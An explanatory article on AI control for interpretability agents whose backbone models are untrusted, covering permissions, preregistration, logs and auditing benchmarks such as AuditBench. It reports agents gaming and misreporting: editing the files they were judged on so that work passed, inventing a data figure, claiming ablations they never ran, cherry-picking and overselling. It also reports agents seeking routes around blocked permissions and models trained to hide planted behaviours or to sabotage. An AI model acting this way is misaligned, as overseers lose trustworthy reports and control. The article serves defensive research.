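# AI control for interpretability agents built on untrusted models

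## Interpretability agents and the case for not trusting their model

An interpretability agent is a language model with tools that plans and runs experiments on another neural network and reports what it finds. The network under study is the target model, and the general-purpose language model inside the agent is the backbone. Researchers build these agents because large networks have far more parts than people can examine by hand. But the backbone is itself a large network that nobody fully understands, as Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) noted in *FIND* when they introduced one of the first such agents. AI control is a way to use such a model anyway, by arranging the work so that it stays safe even if the model has bad aims. For an interpretability agent, this mostly means checking its findings (its claims about the target model, with their evidence) in ways that don't require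 trusting the agent.

### What interpretability looks at

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the network's weights, which often number in the billions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. As the network processes an input, each layer passes intermediate numbers, called activations, to the next. Behavioural testing looks only at inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability also looks at the weights and activations and tries to work out how the network computes its answer.

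Most of the target models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer adds to that list:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and an MLP, a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Because the heads and the MLP each add their own contribution, a researcher can single out one head and examine what it contributed.

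Single neurons are often poor units to study, since many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features: patterns of activation that stand for one recognisable concept and that change the model's behaviour when someone strengthens or suppresses them. A common instrument for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that takes a list of activations h, encodes it as a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. Its training minimises

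‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is then a candidate feature with a number but no name. Somebody has to look at the texts that switch it on and say what it responds to, and a large model can yield millions of them.

A circuit is a group of components that together produce some behaviour. The standard example is induction. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model should predict C, because C followed B the last time. In a two-layer model with attention heads only, one head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. A second head, working at the final B, uses that information to attend to C and makes C more likely as the next token. Larger models have messier versions of the same mechanism. Barez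 and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour, so even a good account of a circuit leaves some of the behaviour unexplained.

The logit lens, a tool used often in this work, applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In a twelve-layer model given the sequence A B C A B, C might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end. The lens can mislead because early layers may not store information in the format that the output step requires. Even a clear result shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

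Activation patching tests for use. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces the output of a chosen component with the value it had on a different input, and measures

effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is some score of the model's output, such as its preference for the right answer. Suppose the model correctly completes "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". If replacing one head's output with its value from a sentence about other people makes "Anna" much less likely, the answer depended on what that head was carrying.

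### The agent's loop

*AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes a simple case in which researchers built an artificial neuron that responds to ground transportation and let an agent test words on it. The agent began with words such as "tree", "happiness" and "car", and "car" produced the strongest response. To find out whether the neuron responded to cars or to vehicles in general, the agent tried planes and boats. It then narrowed its hypothesis and reported that the neuron was selective for road transportation and not for air or sea travel. Later agents follow much the same loop of forming a hypothesis, testing it, revising it and reporting the result, but with more elaborate tools.

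*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of circuits that human researchers had already located. For each component, the agent starts with logit-lens readings and attention patterns (how much a head draws on each earlier token) for ten prompts. In every round, the backbone model reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests further experiments, giving a reason for each. The backbone only produces text, and a separate program runs the tools and returns their output. The run ends when the backbone states a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. The agent then outputs a short description of the component and a summary of the main evidence. Runs averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

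In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) made the revision step more explicit. Before each test, their agent, HyVE, writes a plan that names the prediction, the procedure and the results that would support or refute the hypothesis. It then writes and runs the code and gives a yes-or-no verdict. HyVE carries a refuted hypothesis into the next round as ruled out. Writing the plan is good scientific practice, but the same backbone model still proposes the hypothesis, designs the test, writes the code and decides whether the hypothesis passed, which is a weakness.

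### From labels in one pass to research agents

Before agents, models explained neurons through a fixed procedure. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron and proposed a description. A model then predicted the neuron's activity from the description alone, and the score measured how closely the prediction matched the real activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found these scores too generous. For the 0.6 percent of neurons whose explanations GPT-4 rated best, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so about a third of the predicted activations did not occur, and the explanations missed half of the activations that did occur. Intervening on the neurons produced no evidence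 that they played the causal role the explanations implied.

Later agents chose their own experiments. Schwettmann and colleagues tested theirs on more than 2,000 artificial functions with known structure, and the best agent failed to describe 48 percent of them adequately. It usually described the broad behaviour but missed local exceptions. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) extended the idea to vision with MAIA, a system that could generate and edit images to test what a component responds to. MAIA's successor, presented in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), could write free-form code and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas the original MAIA code used a version of GPT-4.

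By the end of 2025, interpretability research no longer required a specialised system. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) told a conference audience that general coding agents could do it on request, and that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that ran them. The systems of 2026 take on more of the work. They include the circuit explainers of Haklay and Khan and their colleagues, and the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), where a coordinating agent calls one agent to find features and another to explain them. MAIA is also still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version on local models to label visual concepts, stopping each run after 25 rounds.

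Giving agents more autonomy has not reliably made them more accurate. Haklay and colleagues found that their agent performed about as well as a single pass in which the same model read a fixed set of results.

### Why the backbone is a general model

Earlier systems for labelling neurons in vision models relied on specialised networks trained on human data for that one task. An agent has to write code, invent test inputs, read the results and decide what to try next, and a general language model can already do all of this. The model is also easy to replace. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE unchanged on four backbone models and scored it on 84 small circuits whose workings they already knew.

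| Measure (1 is best) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components put in the right category | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuit's overall task identified | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

No backbone was best on every measure, but the small open model, Qwen3-Coder, came last on all three measures of the explanation itself. Anyone who wants good findings therefore has a reason to use a frontier model. The stronger backbones usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed later, through incomplete test plans, broken code and hypotheses that the agent never settled.

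Giving a backbone only a logit lens and a patching function limits what the agent can do directly, but it doesn't change the model's knowledge or tendencies. That knowledge can help the user. *You and Your Research Agent*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of working with such agents, notes that an agent studying a model of DNA would immediately recognize the three triplets of letters that signal the end of a gene's protein-coding stretch, which a pure machine-learning specialist might miss. Broad knowledge can also work against the user, because the backbone may know a published explanation of the circuit it is studying and has some idea of what a convincing research report looks like. Goodfire also saw agents look for another route after permission settings had blocked an action. Limiting the agent to interpretability tools doesn't remove such habits, and the backbone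 can still word its final report however it likes.

### Trusted and untrusted models

In AI control, an untrusted model is one capable enough that its users have not ruled out deliberate deception. The label does not mean that the model is deceptive. A trusted model is usually weaker, and its users judge it unlikely to deceive them deliberately. It can still be wrong, and often will be on hard questions.

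Capable backbones are untrusted more or less by default. Barez and colleagues warn that sufficiently capable models might strategically misreport their internal states, and in their comparison of research approaches they rate automated interpretability "low" on robustness to deception. Interpretability cannot yet confirm that a frontier model's aims are good, and the agents are part of the effort to make that possible.

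AI control means planning a model's work around what would happen if the model had bad aims, without judging whether it does. For most software agents, the worry is a harmful action. An interpretability agent can take harmful actions too, but much of its influence comes from what people believe after reading its reports. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that finds no circuit for deception after examining 30 percent of a model's computation. A reader who takes this to mean the model is safe may approve a dangerous model. A wrong finding can also lead to a wrong repair. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes a system in which an agent would locate the cause of an error in a target model and then change the model permanently.

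The backbone may well be honest, but the checks are still useful because they catch problems other than deception. Without that benefit, it would be reasonable to object that they waste time and computing power on an honest model.

### Three sources of a wrong finding

The first source is honest error, where the agent gets something wrong and reports it in good faith. *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, a LessWrong post, reviewed 50 machine-written explanations of features in a Gemma 2 model and found that 38 percent failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, some described the inputs when the feature was about the output, and some were factually wrong. Those explanations came from a fixed procedure, but the agent built to improve on it only matched its scores. Tan describes an agent that "validated" a component of a circuit by checking whether it appeared in a list the agent already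 had, without running the model. Goodfire's agents sometimes mistook a bug for a breakthrough and accepted an accuracy of 100 percent without questioning it.

Overselling is reporting more success or certainty than the evidence supports. Goodfire found its agents "biased toward optimism". One agent called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal" (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A write-up might also focus on the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. The data may be sound in such cases, but the selection and wording are misleading.

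In deliberate distortion, the model misstates its findings to serve an aim of its own. There is much less evidence of this in interpretability agents. Barez and colleagues discuss strategic misreporting mostly as something capable models might do. The nearest case in Goodfire's account is an agent that could not download a dataset and drew a figure of the trend it expected. Goodfire calls this kind of shortcut deliberate, but the agent openly explained it in its written reasoning, and its behavior seems aimed more at finishing the task than at creating a false belief about the target model.

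A reader who has only the report may not be able to tell which of these categories applies. Tan found agents claiming to have run ablations (experiments that disable a component to see what breaks) when their code contained none. Tan treats this as a kind of hallucination, which would make it an honest error. The same claim could equally come from an agent padding its evidence, or from one trying to make a false claim look tested.

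The transport neuron shows that a team can check an agent's findings without resolving the uncertainty about its motives. Suppose an agent reports that a neuron responds only to road vehicles, when the neuron also responds to trains. The agent may never have tried trains, may have seen the response and left it out because it spoiled a neat story, or may have understood the neuron exactly and wanted to keep that from its users. It could submit the same report in all three cases, and testing the neuron on the word "train" would reveal the error in each. This also answers the objection about cost, since a team that never meets a deceptive model will still need to catch errors from many careless and overoptimistic ones.

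How far to rely on a check depends partly on the agent's motive. A careless agent makes mistakes without regard to where people will check, but an agent that wants to mislead can put false claims where it expects nobody to test, or make each one too small to notice. A check that has caught many honest errors may therefore do worse against deliberate ones, and the only way to find out is to plant deliberate errors and count how many the check misses.

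### What can be checked, and what remains a judgement

Interpretability is an unusually good field for this. Tan calls it "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, standard toolkits exist, and many claims can be tested causally. If an agent says that an attention head moves a name from one part of a sentence to another, someone else can disable the head and check whether the model still does this. Rechecking a patching result requires the model, the prompts and the code, whereas a biologist rechecking a colleague's result may need fresh samples and several months.

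The advantage is greater for measurements than for conclusions. Goodfire contrasts research with software engineering, where an agent can run tests until they all pass. Research has no equivalent signal that an experiment is complete or its conclusion correct. Deciding when to accept a null result, or how suspicious to be of a spectacular one, takes experience that is hard to put into rules.

Even a simple label can require judgement. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues built an agent that did not consistently find that pattern. When they checked 150 more pieces of text, the previous token received the most attention in 42 percent of cases. Anyone can repeat that measurement, but whether 42 percent justifies the label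 depends on what the label is for, and running the model again can't settle that. Broader claims are even harder to judge. Tan notes that human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise: that the method works on other tasks, that the insight holds in other models, or that the concept carries over to similar settings.

Barez and colleagues give a case in which the whole explanation kept changing. It concerned networks that had learned to carry out group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team proposed an account of the algorithm in 2023. A second argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader framework covering the two. Barez and colleagues do not treat the earlier analyses as careless. Several explanations can fit all the evidence collected so far, in which case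 repeating the same experiments will not show which is right.

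## Setting the agent's limits and what it must hand over

A team that wants to check an agent's findings later has to decide before the agent starts what it may do and which files it must return. The team can't rerun an experiment without its code, or tell whether a prediction came before a result if both first appear in the final report.

### Permissions

Seer, a public framework for running interpretability agents, offers two levels of access. In a full sandbox, which is an isolated machine rented for the job, the agent works in a notebook (a document that mixes code with its output) and can run any code on the target model. In a scoped sandbox, it can call only functions the researcher has listed, such as one that takes a text and returns the model's activations. Seer's developers recommend the full sandbox for exploration and the scoped one for controlled experiments. Scoping protects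 the machine that holds the target model, but the agent itself then runs on the user's computer, which also needs limits.

Permission to read a model's internals is separate from permission to intervene on them. The logit lens and attention patterns need only read access, while patching changes activations but not weights. In Seer's *Petri-Style Harness*, one model audits another. The auditor sees only outputs in the black-box version, and can also steer the target's activations in the white-box version. Read-only access is safer, but most claims about mechanism need a causal test, so Haklay and colleagues required their agent to use patching. An agent that has to explain a component needs permission to read and patch activations, but not to save changes to the weights.

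One reason to restrict network access is that the agent may find the answer online. Haklay and colleagues gave their backbone model no search tool, so it could not look up the published explanation, though it might still remember it. Seer can also hide the target model's name from the agent, which makes recall harder. If the agent has no network access, someone has to install the software and data beforehand. This is worth doing carefully, because the Goodfire agent that drew an expected trend in place of real data did so after a download failed.

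Written instructions are not enough to enforce these requirements. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a set of agents that evaluate interpretability research. In early runs, these agents sometimes edited the files they were judging so that the work would pass, although their prompts forbade it. The team then restricted file access and used version control to watch for changes.

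### Who runs the experiments

An invented result can look exactly like a real one when both are text. Haklay and colleagues told their agent not to generate experiment results itself, but they did not have to rely on the agent following that instruction, because a separate program ran every experiment. If that program also writes each request and output to a log that the agent cannot edit, a checker can look up any number in the report and see whether a recorded experiment produced it.

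A notebook is a weaker record because the agent can go back and edit earlier parts, so the final version may contain no trace of failed attempts. Seer's developers count the ability to edit as an advantage. Goodfire prefers notebooks to loose scripts because they keep code, results and comments in one file, whereas agents working with scripts tended to leave many near-duplicates. A team that uses notebooks should have the separate program copy every piece of code and its output as it runs.

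Separate execution shows that a computation took place, but not that it measured what the agent says it measured. If the agent writes a function called "ablation" that disables nothing, the log will contain a number that was actually computed but is wrongly labeled as an ablation result.

Limits on tools restrict an agent's actions, but an agent can write a false report without taking any forbidden action. In one project that Bai and colleagues examined, an agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a proposed circuit, although the circuit on its own scored −4.2 percent of the full model's performance. The agent had run the test and recorded the result, but the conclusion it then wrote was wrong. An agent can also cherry-pick results with any tool it can use more than once. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that research agents had cherry-picked results, and it used another model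 to monitor about 1,600 of their transcripts.

### Fixing the hypothesis and the measure in advance

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. Suppose none of them matters for some behaviour, and an agent tests each one with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. On average, about seven heads will look relevant (144 × 0.05 = 7.2), and a report that describes only the best of them will seem well supported.

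In statistical terms, a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. For a test chosen in advance, when there is no effect,

P(p ≤ 0.05) ≤ 0.05

For a test that the agent picked after looking at the data, the relevant quantity is

P(p ≤ 0.05 | the agent picked this test)

and this can be much higher. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how much higher. They gave four frontier agents simulated data with no effects in it and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 percent of the time. An agent does not have to hunt for significance on purpose to cause this, since looking at the data before choosing the test is enough. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run. The correction did not work, because they had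 also used the data to decide which tests to count.

Psychologists and medical researchers deal with the problem through preregistration, which means committing publicly to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a version for behavioural experiments on AI models, and most of it also applies to interpretability. The plan specifies the exact model version, the full wording of the prompts, which outputs to exclude, the main measure and the result that will decide the question. It also describes any pilot work, including how many prompts the researcher tried first. To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, the effect was strongly positive, absent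 or reversed.

The result that decides whether a hypothesis holds should be a number. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose, from several defensible analyses, the one closest to the hypothesis. The estimates barely moved, but one agent's verdicts on the hypothesis changed. Its plans became less explicit, which left less to check its verdicts against, and in one run it loosened its threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built had to state the purpose of each experiment but did not have to state a threshold. It stopped when it believed its hypothesis was proven across most prompts, so the backbone model decided what counted as proof.

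### The files the agent returns

In 2025 Tan asked for a code repository, a finding and a plan from an interpretability agent. Bai and colleagues ask for more, including the data, a walkthrough of the code and the prompts that people gave the agent. The agent should also hand over a complete log, because each item makes a different check possible.

Without the plan, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it set out to do or quietly switched to a method that gave a better result. The code did not match the plan in 23 percent of the projects that Bai and colleagues evaluated. But their checklist uses the final version of the plan, so an agent could rewrite its plan to fit the results and still pass. The package should also include the first version of the plan and the time the team stored it.

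Without the code, nobody can rerun the experiment or check it against its description. Human work has this problem too. One published repository lacked the scripts for two sets of experiments reported in its paper, so an outsider could not reproduce them.

The data must include the exact inputs and the rule for selecting them. Otherwise, a rerun might give a different answer only because it used a different sample. One of the agents Bai and colleagues studied had scored its circuit on the first 20 examples without reporting this. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found the same problem in two systems that automate whole research projects. Both sometimes used part of a dataset or made up a new one, and did not always disclose this in their finished papers.

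The walkthrough explains which script produces which result, in what order and with what settings. Its main use is to make a blind rerun possible. Bai and colleagues give the plan, the code and the walkthrough to the agent that repeats an experiment, but withhold the report so that the agent can't copy the expected answer. Without a walkthrough, the agent might have to read the report to find out what to do.

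The log has to include failed and abandoned runs, or nobody can count the attempts behind a success. Vaccaro points out that publishing the final code is not enough, because it makes one path reproducible but leaves out the paths the researcher tried before. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect flaws in automated research. It was right 51 percent of the time when it had only the paper, barely better than chance, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the logs and code.

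In the report, the agent states its claim and links it to the evidence. Without the report, a team would have measurements but no explanation to test on new inputs or show to a judge. The report should be a separate file so that the team can withhold it from whoever repeats the work.

### An example with one attention head

Suppose a team asks an agent what head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) does in sentences such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to". This head is a convenient example because human researchers have already described it as copying the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The thresholds below are invented.

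The team gives the agent these permissions:

- It may request four functions, the same ones that Haklay and colleagues provided: listing a prompt's tokens, reading an attention pattern, applying the logit lens and patching an activation.
- It may explore freely on 20 sentences and write new ones of its own.
- It cannot change the weights, use the network or edit the log.
- A separate program runs every request. It opens a further 200 test sentences only after the team has stored the plan.

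After exploring, the agent states its hypothesis: at the last word, the head attends to the recipient's name and makes that name more likely to come next. The measure is

M = log P(recipient's name) − log P(giver's name)

and the effect is the average fall in M when the program replaces the head's output with its value from a sentence about two other people. The plan counts the hypothesis as supported only if the effect is at least 0.5 and at least three times the median for the other eleven heads in the layer. The recipient's name must also receive the most attention in at least 80 percent of the sentences. Half of the sentences mention the recipient first and half mention the giver first, because otherwise a head that always copied the first name would pass.

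Another team might choose 60 percent instead of 80, but the agent has to commit to a figure before it sees the results. The dispute over the "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M shows how much room there is to argue afterwards.

| File | Contents | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Hypothesis, measure, thresholds, summary of the exploratory runs | Agent, with a locked copy kept by the team |
| Code | Scripts that request the runs and calculate M | Agent |
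| Data | Exploratory sentences, test sentences and the sentences used for patching | Agent and team |
| Walkthrough | Order of the scripts, settings, software versions | Agent |
| Log | Every request and output with its time, including errors and abandoned runs | Separate program |
| Report | The claim about the head, its exceptions, and a log entry for each number | Agent |

The log is the only file the agent did not help write, so a checker would start by comparing the report's numbers with it.

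### What the limits cost, and when to loosen them

Computing costs little for an experiment of this size. Seer's developers estimate that renting a graphics processor costs $1 to $2 an hour and that a typical experiment takes 10 to 60 minutes. On a larger scale, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of research by agents, or $22 per agent-hour, including the cost of training models. The delay may matter more, because someone has to read and approve each plan, and Goodfire already finds that human verification is the main bottleneck. Strict plans can also oblige a team to report an analysis it has since recognised as poor, a drawback that Vaccaro accepts.

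The storage a team needs depends on which records it keeps. Saving the residual stream for 200 short sentences in GPT-2 Small takes under 100 megabytes. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, stored at two bytes each, a single token takes 1.3 megabytes and a million tokens take 1.3 terabytes. A team that holds the weights can discard most of this data and recompute it from the inputs and code. It can't do the same for a model it reaches through a company's servers, because the company may change the model without notice, so Vaccaro recommends archiving the full inputs and outputs of such models. The agent's backbone is often one of them, and its messages should be archived too.

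The most serious drawback of requiring a plan that names a hypothesis and a threshold is that the agent explores less. Goodfire gave an agent a model of DNA, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked it only to find interesting features. It picked out one that responded to the genes for ribosomal RNA, a feature that human researchers had independently found and included in a paper. No such plan would have led the agent to this feature, because nobody had told it which feature to test. Goodfire argues that the most ambitious questions cannot be reduced to a checklist or given a stopping point in advance.

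That is a good case for loose limits early on. An agent can have a full notebook inside an isolated machine and follow whatever looks promising, as long as it labels the results as exploratory. When something seems worth claiming, the team stores a plan, moves the agent to the narrower set of functions and tests the claim on inputs the agent has not seen. Vaccaro also allows staged plans, in which the team specifies beforehand how an early result will change the next step. For the attention head, the agent might test the position of the second name instead if patching at the last word has no measurable effect on the 20 exploratory sentences.

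Gunsilius and colleagues let the agent choose its analysis freely and correct for that choice afterwards. They rerun the agent many times on random parts of the data and measure whether it picks the same analysis more often when that analysis looks significant. One agent that had explicitly tried to restrain its own search still picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result looked significant. In simulations, the correction brought the false alarm rate down close to the intended 5 percent. But the correction assumes that the agent's way of choosing is stable and that the agent accurately reports the analysis it ran, and a team using an untrusted model cannot assume either.

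## Trying the agent on models with a known hidden behaviour

Before using an agent on an unfamiliar model, a team can test it on one whose hidden behaviour the team already knows. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains an unusual behaviour into a language model and keeps the behaviour secret. Auditors investigate the model and submit a report, which the first group grades against the true answer. Nobody has a true answer to grade against when an agent studies an ordinary model.

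In an early game, Anthropic had four teams of human researchers investigate the same model. The model had learned to exploit flaws in a reward model (the system that scores a language model's answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. As a result, it had about fifty strange habits, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. Three of the four teams worked out the hidden aim.

Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can run an agent on the same game many times, each time with no memory of earlier runs. This lets them estimate how often the agent succeeds, and test whether a new tool helps by comparing many runs with and without it.

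### Many runs, one answer

In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same target model to an agent with chat, a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools. A single run solved the game 13 percent of the time. The agent tended to stick with an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop. This raised the success rate to 42 percent.

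That is a large improvement, but it is less than the separate runs should have made possible. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes on this work, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, give the number of pooled reports as ten. With p = 0.13 and n = 10, the formula gives 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75. About three quarters of the pools should therefore have contained a correct report, yet the combined answer was correct only 42 percent of the time. The combining step must have failed in at least 44 percent of the pools that contained a correct report (1 − 42/75). Even with five reports per pool, about half of the pools should have contained a correct one, which is still more than 42 percent.

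Independence is a fair assumption here, since there was one target and the parallel agents all started from the same state. The bottleneck was choosing the right report. By the same arithmetic, 37 percent of pools contain exactly one correct report and 38 percent contain two or more, so in about half of the pools that contain a correct report, it has to be picked out from nine wrong ones. Voting would work only if the wrong reports gave different answers, and agents that fixate on early hypotheses may well fixate on the same ones.

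Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, saw the same problem on a larger scale. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, scored them and wrote a summary for each model. Its summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had almost always flagged the evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost it when condensing thousands of transcripts into one report. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours.

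Testing for a named behaviour may be much easier than finding an unnamed one. Anthropic's 2025 work included a second agent that received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88 percent of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The targets were different from the one in the auditing game, so the 88 percent is not directly comparable with the 42 percent there. Still, a team with ten candidate answers could build a test for each instead of asking another model which report sounds best.

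A single target is a narrow test, and Anthropic also developed and tested the investigating agent on the same game. It warned that this overlap might make the results unrepresentative.

### AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 targets by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others depend on context, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or criticising AI regulation when a specific law comes up.

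The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. One planting method trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other trained it on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. The milder training against confession had the model imitate answers with any admission removed. The stronger training, a method called KTO, also penalised the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on the documents confessed in about 51 percent of test prompts before the training against confession, and in about 2 percent after the stronger version.

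The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in most settings it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if a language model judge decides that any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model in each of 13 tool settings, for a total of 11,648 runs.

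| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

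The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only the target's inputs and outputs. In text completion, for example, the target continues plain text outside the usual chat format. The helper is a second model that writes many varied prompts, runs the target on them and returns the results. The techniques did not improve the agent's score without the helper.

White-box tools, which read or change the target's activations, helped on some targets and hurt on others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest targets, which had learned their hidden behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. On targets with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by three to four points. The hardest targets had this stronger training and had learned their behaviour from conversations. The average success rate on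 these targets was 22.2 percent across all tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

A white-box tool can still make a large difference in a particular case. With chat alone, the agent identified the hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 runs on an easy target. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because it saw active features for AI governance and regulation and then asked about AI policy. With activation oracles, which are models that describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools that had a helper, so it did not need access to the target's internals to find this behaviour.

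The overall averages also obscure large differences between targets. With chat alone, the agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs but deference to users in only 17 of 64. If every target had a 35.5 percent chance of being identified in each run, 16 runs would almost always be enough (1 − 0.645¹⁶ ≈ 99.9 percent). But repeating an investigation helps only when the agent sometimes gets the answer, and an agent that never asks the kind of question that triggers the behaviour will just produce more wrong reports.

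### Why good evidence can fail to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested some of the tools without the agent, by checking whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Several tools that passed this test did little to raise the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often don't use the tools they are given. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used text completion. When agents could write the start of the target's answer, they often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. This explains much of the helper's value, because the helper generates varied inputs automatically and doesn't depend on the agent to keep trying.

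Some tools also distract the agent from better lines of inquiry. Steering a target towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them. With the Petri transcripts, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used the questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The transcripts raised the number of successful runs on deference to users from 17 to 41 of 64, but lowered it on animal welfare from 60 to 37.

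The third difficulty is turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the answer, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another case, the Petri summaries directly described a target that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent reported that the target was flattering the user.

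The same difficulty arises with a newer tool. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, and then trained a small add-on that makes such a model describe what it has learned. The add-on produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 AuditBench targets (89 percent). The standard agent, using the add-on as a tool, succeeded in 59 percent of runs. Even when the add-on produced a correct description, the agent still had to recognise it among the wrong ones.

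Those wrong descriptions can be common. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the add-on to two models that had learned to underperform on purpose, 33.0 percent of its answers mentioned such behaviour, compared with 15.8 percent for comparable models that had not learned it. On a reconstruction of the target from Anthropic's original game, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 planted habits, but never the aim that connected them, which was to please the reward model.

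The 59 percent is the highest AuditBench score so far, though the lead may be small. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53 percent, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for text completion with a helper. Both scores come from AuditBench's standard agent, which runs on a small model much weaker than current frontier models, so a newer model may use the same tools better.

### Pando and the equal-budget comparison

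An agent with white-box tools may identify a hidden behaviour just by talking to the target, without help from the tools. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues designed the *Pando* benchmark to separate the contribution of the tools from that of the conversation. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields of information. Each copy follows a hidden rule that uses between one and four of those fields. For example, a model deciding whether to buy a car might be given its price, colour, brand and other details, and answer yes only if the car is new and costs less than a certain amount.

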